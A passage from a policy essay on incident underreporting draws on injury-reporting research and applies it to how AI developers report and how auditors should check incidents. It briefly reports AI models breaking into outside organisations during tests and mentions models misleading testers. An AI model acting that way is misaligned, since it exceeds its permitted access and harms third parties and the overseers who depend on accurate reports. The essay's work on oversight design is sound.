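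The evidence on a workplace's general attitude to safety is better. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the OSHA logs of 38 contractors at one large construction site with medical claims from the insurance that covered the site. Companies whose workers described a poor safety climate had left 81 percent of eligible injuries off their logs, compared with 47 percent at companies with a good climate. Abolishing prizes would not necessarily fix a poor climate, because a supervisor could still shout at anyone who reports an injury.

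### Drug tests after an accident

Punishment can discourage reporting, just as the loss of a prize can. GAO estimated that 69 percent of manufacturers disciplined workers for unsafe practices, and that 56 percent tested for drugs or alcohol after an incident. Some of this discipline is unrelated to reporting, as when a supervisor warns someone for not wearing goggles. But if every reported accident leads to a test, a worker can avoid the test by not reporting.

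The best study of such testing is *Does Post-Accident Drug Testing Reduce Injuries?* (Morantz and Mas, 2008), which uses five years of injury claims from an American retail chain with more than 100,000 employees. The chain already tested job applicants and any employee whose behaviour aroused suspicion. Between late 2004 and early 2006, it added a saliva test for employees who reported an accident, starting at different times in 17 districts. In practice, it dismissed everyone who tested positive. Morantz and Mas compared these districts with 27 others that had not introduced the test.

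Workers' compensation claims fell by about 12 percent, and reports of injuries that needed only first aid fell by 18 percent. To check the result, Morantz and Mas assigned imaginary start dates to randomly chosen districts a thousand times. Less than 1 percent of these trials produced a fall in claims as large as the real one.

Fewer claims could mean that workers used fewer drugs, were more careful, or hid their injuries. Morantz and Mas therefore looked at injuries that are easy to hide, such as wrist pain that develops over months. The company's policy excluded these gradual injuries from testing, although head office told supervisors to test when in doubt. The percentages below are calculated from the study's coefficients.

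| Type of claim | Change in sudden injuries | Change in gradual injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with lost wages | −12% | −42% |
| Claims with medical costs only | −15% | −24% |
| First-aid reports | −19% | −40% |

Gradual injuries fell more in every category, though the difference in the middle row could be due to chance. Sobriety seems unlikely to explain the larger drop in gradual injuries such as strained wrists. Cuts provide another check because bleeding makes them hard to hide. First-aid reports of cuts rose by 19 percent after testing began, while those of other injuries fell by 27 percent. But claims with only medical costs showed no such difference between cuts and other injuries, and Morantz and Mas describe their evidence of underreporting as "circumstantial".

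They also found that full-time workers, who had more to lose from dismissal, reduced their claims more than part-timers did. Workers who filed claims did so slightly faster than before, probably because the new test reminded everyone of the company's rule to report accidents at once. That reminder should have increased reporting, so the test may have deterred more claims than the totals indicate. Drug Policy Facts' *Post-Accident Drug Testing Discourages Accident Reporting* reproduces Morantz and Mas's warning that unreported hazards could get worse and that the cost of treatment could move from the company to workers and their health insurers.

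### League tables at Network Rail

In April 2010 Britain's rail regulator noticed that Network Rail, which runs the country's tracks, and its contractors were reporting about one lost-time injury (more than three days off work) for every major injury, such as a broken bone. This was odd because less serious injuries normally outnumber serious ones by a wide margin.

After pressure from the Unite union, Network Rail asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) to investigate. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) estimated that the company's maintenance and construction divisions had failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries in five years, or 37 to 42 percent of the total. (RIDDOR is the British regulation that requires the reports.) RSSB assumed that the true ratio was 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries for every major one. It based this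 on similar industries, the company's earlier figures and the company's reports after mid-2010, when the ratio had climbed back to 2.7. Reporting thus recovered within months of the regulator asking about it.

RSSB concluded that most of the omissions were deliberate. Front-line staff decided not to report injuries they knew they should, some managers used incentives to discourage reports, and some contractors had unwritten policies against reporting. To improve safety, Network Rail had set numerical safety targets, ranked its contractors in league tables and written injury rates into their contracts. Contractors had also come to rely more on temporary workers with no guaranteed hours.

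The directors' bonuses attracted most of the public anger. SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011) recalls that Unite had attacked bonuses for seven directors that depended partly on the safety record. RSSB found that injury figures affected bonuses only indirectly, through the judgement of a pay committee, and did not think this had been a significant cause of underreporting. It also found no evidence that directors had told anyone to hide injuries. RSSB relied on confidential interviews that it had not designed as a representative sample, and few people would admit to hiding an injury for a bonus. Its account is still believable, because a contractor that feared for its next contract had a reason to keep its numbers down without an order from the top.

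The directors believed the fall in the accident rate was real and credited it to better equipment, better working practices and the league tables. An AI company's board could make the same mistake if it set a target for fewer incidents and then congratulated staff on meeting it.

### The employers' defence and OSHA's changes of position

Employers reply that incentive programmes prevent injuries, and some research supports this. *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control* summarises studies in which rewards, especially money, made workers behave more safely, although the effect faded over time. Three of the six studies in GAO's review also found that incentive programmes reduced injury rates.

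Those three studies don't settle the matter. Two of them combined prizes for low injury rates with prizes for safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard, so their results can't show which kind worked. The third tested them separately and found that prizes for safe behaviour reduced the injury rate, while prizes for low rates had no effect. A study that measures success by reported injuries also can't distinguish a safer workplace from one where workers report fewer of their injuries. Watching whether workers wear their harnesses avoids this problem.

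Occupational Health & Safety's *Drug Testing & Safety* (2014) recommends drug testing after accidents to promote safety by sending employees a clear message, and to reduce the employer's liability and insurance claims. In many states, an insurer can reduce or refuse a worker's compensation after a positive test. A worker who has taken drugs therefore risks losing both the job and the compensation by reporting an injury, and has little reason to report one that can be hidden.

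OSHA has changed its position several times. Its ergonomics standard of 2000 required employers to make sure their policies did not discourage reports of strain injuries, but Congress cancelled the standard the next year. In 2011 OSHA barred workplaces with rate-based prizes from the Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with good safety systems and low injury rates from routine inspections. One regional office estimated that nearly 20 percent of its participants were breaking the new rule. In 2012 OSHA warned that some prizes might break the law against retaliation. According to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012), the agency suggested alternatives such as T-shirts for members of safety committees and small rewards for suggestions.

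By 2017 OSHA was telling employers that automatic testing after every accident would improperly discourage reporting. Vigilant's *Think twice when conducting post-accident drug testing on employees* (2017) advised employers to decide first whether the employee's actions could have contributed to the accident. In an October 2018 memorandum, OSHA told its regional offices that most post-accident testing and most rate-based prizes were lawful, as long as employers did not use them to punish people for reporting. Neither position had much research behind it. In 2012 GAO had found only one study of how post-accident testing affects reporting, by Morantz and Mas.

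Although this evidence is incomplete, it suggests that employers have little reason to offer prizes for a low injury count. Prizes for safe behaviour can encourage safety without giving anyone a reason to hide an injury.

### What a candid report can cost an AI developer

For an AI developer, the worst consequence of reporting an incident may be a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under the state's Unfair Competition Law rather than its AI safety law, SB 53. According to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper safeguards and misled the public about it. He wants the court to impose civil penalties and order the company to change its practices.

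OpenAI published a technical report on a breach that California did not require it to report, and the state sued within four months. Other developers could easily see the lawsuit as punishment for candour. But OpenAI could not safely have stayed silent, because Hugging Face could have made the breach public. Bonta also said that OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents, so the complaint is partly about withholding information.

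The suit matters more for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know about it until Anthropic told them. A developer in that position creates most of its own legal risk by disclosing the incident. If the California court penalises careless testing but gives credit for prompt disclosure, companies will have less reason to stay silent. If it treats a company's own account mainly as an admission of fault, other companies' lawyers will probably advise them to publish less.

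The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). An investigation like this can obtain a company's internal files even if the company has reported nothing, so it may uncover hidden incidents, which raises p. But it also gives staff a reason to write less down, which would harm the company's own record as well as any later report.

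Technical people want more detail in incident records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain, including the agent's use of tools and what it read from and wrote to memory. The paper notes that such reports may also serve as evidence of liability, and that courts may need forensic proof. EU rules on high-risk systems require companies to keep logs for at least six months, and GovAI wants the law to specify what data frontier developers must preserve. Rules like these make it harder for a company to protect itself by keeping poor records.

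A share offering can also make a company less willing to report incidents. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) covers the company's filing to go public in late October. Any company in that position has reason to worry about an embarrassing report in the weeks before investors set a price. But investors may sue a company that hides something material from them. An offering therefore encourages companies to disclose the most serious incidents but discourages them from disclosing smaller ones that no securities rule covers, including most near misses.

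Delays to new models may be more expensive than fines. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened its security and paused some work on a model called Astra. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that this caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Most of that came from fixing the problem, which a responsible company would have done even if it had kept the breach secret, so it doesn't belong in C. Delays would belong in C if a regulator, or the company's own rules, allowed a release only when a model had a clean record. An engineer who found a problem the week before a launch would then be in the same position as a worker whose injury costs the whole team its bonus. Approval for release should instead depend on whether staff looked properly for incidents and fixed what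 they found, and a model with several well-investigated incidents should still be able to get it.

Reporting has benefits too. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and asked for a stricter version in August 2026. An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks the request may help the company look responsible to regulators and investors, and may also burden smaller competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a reporting duty that covers every developer makes honesty less of a disadvantage, because a company that reports no longer looks worse than rivals that keep quiet.

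### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise that, within stated limits, the government will not use a timely, truthful report to punish the company that made it. GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours for AI incidents to encourage early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, similarly proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

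The obvious objection to a broad safe harbour is that it could protect companies that have harmed someone. If a developer tests a dangerous model carelessly and the model breaks into a hospital's network, the developer could escape punishment by filling in a form, and the hospital might lose its claim for damages. Other developers would also have less reason to spend money on prevention, since the threat of liability is part of their incentive to be careful, and getting more reports would not justify causing more incidents.

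A narrower promise avoids much of this loss. The law could bar officials from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from system logs, witnesses or the victim's records. California could then still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, using evidence from Hugging Face and documents obtained in court. The law could also waive penalties only for late discovery or minor procedural breaches, and exclude recklessness, repeated failures to fix a known fault and reports that leave out important facts. Victims should keep their right to compensation in every case.

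A narrower promise, however, removes less of the legal risk of reporting. A company's lawyers will point out that investigators can use a report to decide where to look, even if nobody can use it as evidence in court. A safe harbour that leaves this risk in place may persuade companies to report doubtful cases and near misses, but not the incidents most likely to lead to a large lawsuit.

The injury survey shows that immunity from one agency can achieve little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not fine employers for the injuries they report to it, but employers copy their answers from a log that OSHA inspectors, customers and managers use to judge them. Similarly, a promise of immunity from California's emergency office would not bind the FTC, another state or a private plaintiff. An AI safe harbour would probably need to be federal to have much effect, or at least cover the officials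 and courts that the company fears most.

A safe harbour also works best alongside a real chance of detection. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $2 million, of which $1.9 million is legal risk created by the report. If the penalty for not reporting is $1 million, silence is cheaper even when detection is certain. A safe harbour that removed the legal risk would cut the cost of reporting to $100,000. Silence would still be cheaper at a 5 percent chance of detection, because the expected penalty would be only $50,000, but reporting would be cheaper if the chance rose above 10 percent.

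Regulators could go further and reward good reporting with money. IAPS suggests that developers make a bond-like payment upfront and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. Companies that stayed silent could then lose money. But if a company that reports nothing gets its payment back automatically, the scheme works like a prize for an incident-free year. The regulator would need to tie repayment to company actions it can check, such as searching a required share of test records and keeping the logs.

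Direct rewards for reports have had limited success in hospitals. In interviews for *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*, Indonesian nurses asked for better rewards for reporting, but the paper also cites a randomised experiment in which the effect of incentives did not last. Paying AI developers for each report would have a further drawback, since a developer could produce hundreds of trivial reports from automated alerts.

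No government has tested whether a safe harbour increases candid reporting by AI developers, so a pilot is a reasonable next step. It could start with reports of near misses that harmed nobody outside the company. Protecting these reports would reduce public accountability the least, and the public has the most to learn from them because few laws require them.

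## Auditing a company's records

A regulator can use a records audit to raise the chance of detecting a hidden incident. An outsider goes through the evidence a company holds, works out which incidents it should have reported, and compares them with those it did report.

### OSHA's audits of injury logs

Each year in the 2000s, OSHA audited a representative sample of about 250 worksites, drawn from roughly 130,000 with 40 or more workers in manufacturing or 22 other hazardous industries. At each site, an inspector randomly selected employees and asked the employer for their files, which could include compensation claims, medical records, accident reports and absence records. The inspector used these files to work out which injuries belonged in the injury log, then compared this rebuilt log with the employer's. The inspector also checked whether the employer had copied its totals correctly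 when it sent them to OSHA.

Suppose the inspector visits a warehouse with 200 employees and samples 50 of them. Their files show six recordable injuries, but the log lists only four. A clinic's bill for stitches shows one of the missing cases. In the other, the worker received only first aid, but the payroll shows four days of sick leave right after an accident report. An inspector who asked only for medical files would have missed the second case.

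All of these files come from the employer, and the only other source is the workers. When GAO reviewed the audits in 2009, it found that OSHA let inspectors decide whether to interview workers. Inspectors held interviews in about half of the 753 audits of records for 2003 to 2005, and in 72 percent of the audits with interviews, they spoke to fewer workers than the procedures recommended. Many workers had left or were unavailable. OSHA's written procedures did not tell inspectors to pick substitutes, and several inspectors had missed the training in which officials gave that instruction.

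Workers had left partly because the audits came so late. OSHA spent a year collecting employers' totals, then gave inspectors until the following September to finish the audits. If a worker was hurt in January 2007, an inspector might not ask about it until the summer or autumn of 2009. Some inspectors told GAO that they rarely learned of an unrecorded injury from an interview, because workers who were still there might not remember it. This is weak evidence against interviews themselves, since nobody had tried them a month after the injury.

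Audits were also rare, and an average eligible site had a 1 in 520 chance of one in any year. At today's maximum fine of $16,550 for an ordinary violation, the expected penalty would be about $32. Inspectors also look at logs during ordinary safety inspections, so the real deterrent was somewhat larger. A sample of 250 is enough to estimate the national accuracy rate to within a few percentage points, but it gives an individual employer very little reason to worry about an audit.

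OSHA's contractor, Eastern Research Group, calculated from these audits that employers' records were over 90 percent accurate, and OSHA cited this to justify using the data to choose worksites for inspection. The matching studies found much larger gaps, with about 30 percent of eligible claims missing in Washington. The two kinds of study covered different workplaces and cases, but the source of the evidence probably explains part of the difference. An injury that a worker never mentioned does not appear in the employer's files, so an auditor who reads only those files will count the log as complete. The 90 percent figure is therefore better evidence of whether employers logged the injuries they had on file than of whether they captured all injuries.

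### What closer inspection turned up

The U.S. Department of Labor welcomed the review, and OSHA agreed to require interviews, shorten the delay and update its list of industries. OSHA had already begun a special enforcement programme on recordkeeping (2009 to 2012). *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses* (Fagan and Hodgson, 2017) reports that inspectors found recordkeeping violations in close to half of the facilities they visited. The programme at first targeted worksites that reported low injury rates in industries with normally high rates, so this figure is not an estimate for all employers. A violation can also be a wrong count of days rather than a missing injury.

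In a much older review, GAO found under-recording at about a quarter of employers in two studies, but judged that none of the studies it examined gave a reliable national figure.

The interviews may have been the most useful part of the new programme. Workers told inspectors that they feared reprisals and that employers disciplined people who got hurt. Fagan and Hodgson consider these the most important causes of underreporting. Later inspections found that some poultry plants ran their own medical units, whose policies discouraged both reporting and recording. A file review could easily miss this problem. If a company nurse treats a damaged wrist with ice and painkillers for weeks and never sends the worker to a doctor, the medical file will show only first aid and will match the log.

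Frequent inspections don't guarantee honest records either. Federal law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in April 2010, investigators from the Mine Safety and Health Administration found that the operator had failed to report injuries. Staff had also written some hazards in an internal record book but left them out of the official one that inspectors read. An auditor therefore needs access to the records that staff use to do their work, as well as those they prepare for the regulator.

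Injured American railway workers claim compensation from their employer rather than an insurance fund, so each large railway has a claims department with its own files on who was hurt. Since the late 1990s, the Federal Railroad Administration has required railways to have a written plan for passing this information to the people who report injuries, and to audit their own reporting at least once a year. Federal auditors can compare the reports with the claims files. This is a good design, but the rule's existence is not evidence that reporting became more accurate.

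### The Volks ruling

In 2006 OSHA cited Volks Constructors, a Louisiana company, for failing to log injuries from as early as 2002. Federal law bars OSHA from issuing a citation more than six months after a violation occurs. OSHA argued that a missing entry was a continuing violation, because employers must keep each year's log for five years and the log stays wrong until someone corrects it.

In April 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected this argument. It held that the violation occurs when the seven-day deadline for recording an injury passes, and that OSHA has six months from then to issue a citation. The five-year rule covers keeping a log, not completing it. An employer can therefore be cited for throwing away an accurate log in the third year, but not for leaving out an injury once about six months have passed.

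On the timetable in GAO's review, this ruling would have made every missing entry that an inspector found too old to punish. Even an injury on 31 December 2007 had to be recorded in the first week of January 2008, so the time to cite a missing entry would have ended in July 2008. OSHA did not choose which sites to audit until early 2009. In December 2016, OSHA issued a rule to restore the continuing duty, but Congress cancelled the rule a few months later.

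An AI law could easily have the same flaw, since months can pass before anyone notices an incident and longer before an auditor arrives. A legislature can avoid it by stating that the duty to report continues until the company reports, or by starting the time limit when the regulator learns of the incident. The law should also punish failing to create required records at least as heavily as destroying them.

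### Changing who pays the auditor

None of this evidence shows whether audits make records more accurate. OSHA's audits measured accuracy at a single point in time, and its enforcement programme counted violations. Neither compared similar companies with and without an audit. The best such comparison concerns factory smoke and waste water in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own state-approved auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the next contract.

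Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool.
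- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Audits under the old system were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when the true share was 59 percent. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful about the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the conditions they worked under and not from hiring more honest people.

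The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of plants under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The researchers measured emissions in a separate survey, so the result does not depend on what the auditors chose to report.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got random assignment, the common pool and the repeat measurements together. Each plausibly helped. Random assignment and a fixed fee remove the auditor's reason to please the plant, but an auditor paid a fixed fee could still save effort by inventing readings, and repeat measurements make that risky. A regulator that copied only one of these changes could not count on an 80 percent improvement.

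AI audits would be easier to check than smoke readings in one way and harder in another. Smoke changes from day to day, so two honest readings can disagree. If a developer has preserved its logs, a second auditor can read the same file as the first, so any disagreement must come from judgement or carelessness. But a particulate reading can be compared with a legal limit, whereas auditors may honestly disagree about whether an agent's action was "significant". The comparison with smoke readings therefore works best where the law lists observable events.

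### Safer workplaces and better records

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied inspections in California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in hazardous industries to inspect. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury claims at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, and their cost fell by 26 percent.

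These were full inspections, unlike the OSHA visits of the 1980s that ended once the log showed a low rate. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of log entries. That avoids a problem with logs, since an inspection may push an employer to keep a better log, and the extra entries would hide a real fall in injuries. The inspections could also have frightened workers out of filing small claims. In that case the remaining claims should have been more expensive on average, but the estimates of claim numbers and cost together imply that the average claim became about 18 percent cheaper. The cost estimate is less precise, so this is only partial reassurance.

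The study is good evidence that random inspections prevent injuries, but it didn't measure whether the inspected employers' logs became more accurate. The Gujarat experiment is unusual because it measured both accuracy and harm.

An audit programme can raise the number of reported incidents while reducing the number that happen. Suppose that 100 AI incidents happen in a year and companies report 50 of them. An audit programme then makes companies more careful and improves their reporting, so that the next year 90 incidents happen and companies report 80 percent of them. The published count rises from 50 to 72. Someone who looked only at that count would think incidents had risen by 44 percent, when they had fallen by 10 percent. To evaluate an AI audit programme, a regulator needs a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the count, such as the share of sampled cases that the company had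 reported correctly.

In a later experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra ones at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves, apparently because inspectors already knew roughly where to look. Random selection gives a fair estimate across all companies and means that any of them can be visited, but inspectors find more of the worst cases when they choose where to go. A regulator should use both methods and keep their results separate.

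### Preserving the evidence

A developer can delete the evidence for an AI audit before the auditor arrives, so rules on keeping records have to apply well before the audit. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk AI systems is too short for a yearly audit. A developer could delete the record of a January incident in July, before an auditor came in December. OSHA, by contrast, requires employers to keep injury logs for five years. For AI logs, a two-year minimum would cover a yearly audit even if it started late.

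Keeping every conversation with users for two years would be expensive and would invade their privacy. A narrower record-keeping rule may be enough, because most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened in a developer's own tests or internal use, where there are fewer private conversations to protect. The rule could cover transcripts of those runs, records of network connections, the settings of each test environment, alerts from monitoring programs, and what staff decided to do about each alert.

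The auditor must also be able to tell whether the logs are complete. An injury auditor can check them against the payroll, which lists everyone who could have been hurt. An AI auditor can check them against the records engineers use to schedule and pay for computing time, since every test uses some. If these records show 10,000 runs and the company produces 9,400 transcripts, the auditor should ask about the other 600.

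A developer could make later edits detectable by sending the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's logs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and if the file is altered, recalculating the hash gives a different code. The regulator would learn nothing about the contents, but an auditor could recalculate the hash a year later and confirm that the logs were the originals. This would not reveal anything the developer never logged.

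### How many cases to read

Auditors should sample two kinds of record separately. A sample of records of events that staff noticed but decided not to report, such as closed internal investigations and dismissed alerts, tests the company's judgement. A sample of raw transcripts, which staff may never have read, tests whether the company notices incidents at all.

The arithmetic is the same for both. If a share *q* of the records contains an unreported incident, the chance that *n* random draws include none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one therefore requires *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*) draws.

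| Share of records with an unreported incident | Random draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A small team of auditors can review 59 files in a few days. If they find no unreported incidents, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of all the files contain one. This assumes that they recognise every incident in the sample. If they miss one in five, they need 74 files for the same confidence.

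Finding one unreported incident is easier than estimating how many there are. An auditor who found three in 59 files would estimate a share of 5 percent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent. A company with only 200 dismissed alerts should therefore expect the auditor to read them all.

Raw transcripts are much harder to audit. Reading 30,000 of them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and might still miss rare incidents. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs were involved in break-ins. An auditor would have needed to read a random sample of about 55,000 runs, or 39 percent of the total, for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the six.

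A risk-based sample can greatly reduce the number of runs an auditor has to check. Suppose that a million runs contain 100 incidents, and that 80 of these are among the 20,000 runs in which a model connected to an address outside its test environment. An auditor who sampled only those 20,000 runs would need to check about 750 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one incident, compared with 30,000 when sampling from all million. The other 20 incidents would be among the remaining 980,000 runs, where an auditor would need to check well over 100,000 at random for the same chance of finding one. These incidents might include a model misleading its testers.

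Auditors will therefore need software to read most of the transcripts. They should not rely only on the developer's own monitoring program, because it may again miss incidents that it missed when they happened. An auditor could run a different program over the same logs and have people read every transcript that only one of the programs flagged, plus a few thousand random transcripts that neither flagged. The auditor could also plant known incidents to measure how many each program misses. The auditor's program should preferably use another developer's model, because models from the same company may miss the same incidents.

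Interviews can turn up information that isn't in the logs. The auditor, not the company, should choose the interviewees and any replacements, and should speak to them without their managers present. Interviewees should include contractors, such as the one that ran Anthropic's test environment. Prompt interviews matter at least as much here as they did for OSHA, because an engineer is more likely to remember an odd test from last month than one from two years ago. Quarterly interviews would therefore work better than one long visit a year.

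The auditor can ask engineers which event in the past three months worried them most, then look for it in the company's register. If several people describe an event that the register lacks, the auditor has learned of a possible omission that a sample of 59 files could easily have missed.

### California's new auditors

California is establishing a profession of AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. In September 2026 the Governor signed two laws, which *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) describes as the first framework of its kind in the nation. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may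 sell audits the law covers. The Governor has since told agencies to speed up work on both laws.

Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. The text of the first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that a company does not have to engage one of these organisations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, lists several California bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature. One was SB 53 itself, an early version of which would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General.

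Industry groups resisted such requirements, telling the legislature that AI auditing hardly existed as a profession and lacked agreed standards, rules of conduct and practitioners. They had a point, because a compulsory audit by someone who doesn't know what to look for could give false reassurance. The two new laws weaken this objection to future requirements. But until audits are required, the companies with the most to hide can decline them.

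SB 813 lets a company pay its auditor at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report. But the old system in Gujarat could fail even without such a bonus, because the plant chose its auditor each year. The auditor's future income depended on keeping the plant happy, even when the current year's fee was fixed. SB 813 also requires the agency to consider whether auditors manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the client's control. Those criteria could help, depending on how strictly the agency writes them, but an auditor can meet both and still want the client to rehire it next year.

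AB 1405's limits on auditors working for the companies they audit became weaker as the bill passed through the legislature. The version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law forbids an auditor from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. It also forbids audits where a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. An auditor could still write a lenient report and seek a job with the company a few days after finishing it.

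The register will let people report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. Complaints may expose a dishonest auditor whose own staff object. They are less likely to expose a lenient one, since a developer that gets an undeserved clean report has no reason to complain and the public can't see the logs. In Gujarat, engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' work without waiting for complaints.

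SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer has an incident procedure, a trained team and a reporting form without reading any transcripts. In Washington, employers that followed OSHA's recordkeeping rules were no more likely than others to have complete records. The agency's criteria under SB 813 should therefore require auditors of incident reporting to sample cases and rebuild part of the register.

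In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would require companies to undergo independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment, and would widen incident reporting. The recommendations are not yet law. They would fill the largest gap in the two September laws by making outside checks compulsory, but the announced list does not settle who would choose or pay the verifiers. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and they produced mostly false readings for years.

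The table compares the main schemes on the features that the experiment changed.

| Scheme | Compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Routine repeat checks on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Yes | The plant | The plant | No |
| Gujarat, experiment | Yes | Random assignment | A common pool | Yes, on a random sample |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company | The company may pay | None specified |
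| California, November 2026 proposals | Yes | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Illinois, SB 315 as passed by the legislature | Yes, yearly for large developers | The developer | The developer | None specified |

Illinois will be the first real test of compulsory audits. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work and requires the auditor to name any conflicts of interest, describe the method used and sign the results. State officials can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. These requirements are valuable, and a lead auditor who signs a false statement takes a personal risk. But the developer still hires the auditor, an arrangement that gave auditors a reason to be lenient under the old Gujarat system. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would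 also have developers hire a licensed auditor twice a year.

American listed companies hire and pay their own financial auditors, and defenders of company payment can cite this in support. But a separate public body has inspected those auditors' work since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and investors can sue over false accounts. AI auditors have no such inspector yet. If California keeps company payment, it should at least have a second team re-examine a random sample of each auditor's cases.

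Paying auditors from a common pool would be better. The state could charge large developers a fee in proportion to their revenue or computing power, use that money to pay auditors a fixed rate, and assign them at random from those without a conflict of interest. The companies would still bear the cost, but none of them could reward or punish its own auditor. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposes something similar, with government or pooled funding so that evaluators can stay financially independent of any one developer. However, developers would hire the evaluators themselves under that framework, so they would still choose their auditors.

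Random assignment will be difficult at first because few people can audit a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for one or hope to. If only five firms qualify and three have ties to the company, drawing lots between the other two achieves little. Government staff could do some of the first audits, or the state could borrow specialists from universities. Ziosi and colleagues' call for California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI developers is partly about this shortage.

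SB 813 allows companies to pay their auditors but does not require it, so the agency may be able to favour pooled funding and repeat checks in the criteria it writes before 2028. Because there are only a few large developers to audit, the agency could also run a small trial. Two firms would audit each developer from the same preserved logs, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned and paid by the state. If both found about the same number of unreported incidents, the state could leave payment as it is. If the assigned firms found many more, California would have its own evidence for changing who pays.

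## Checking reports against records the company does not control

An auditor who reads only a company's own files can't find an injury the company never recorded. But when a machine cuts off a worker's finger, a hospital usually makes its own record, which the employer can't alter. A regulator who obtains that record can check whether the employer reported the injury.

Researchers use such records to estimate how many injuries a national count misses. An estimate can be years late, use records with the names removed, and allow for some wrong matches. But to catch a particular company that failed to report, an inspector needs the employer's name soon enough to act on it, and legal permission to use it. A wrong match sends the inspector to an innocent employer. Inspectors can't use the SOII for this because, as *Surveillance of work-related amputations in Michigan using multiple data sources*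 (Largo and Rosenman, 2014) points out, the Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps each company's answers confidential, even from OSHA.

### The 24-hour rule for severe injuries

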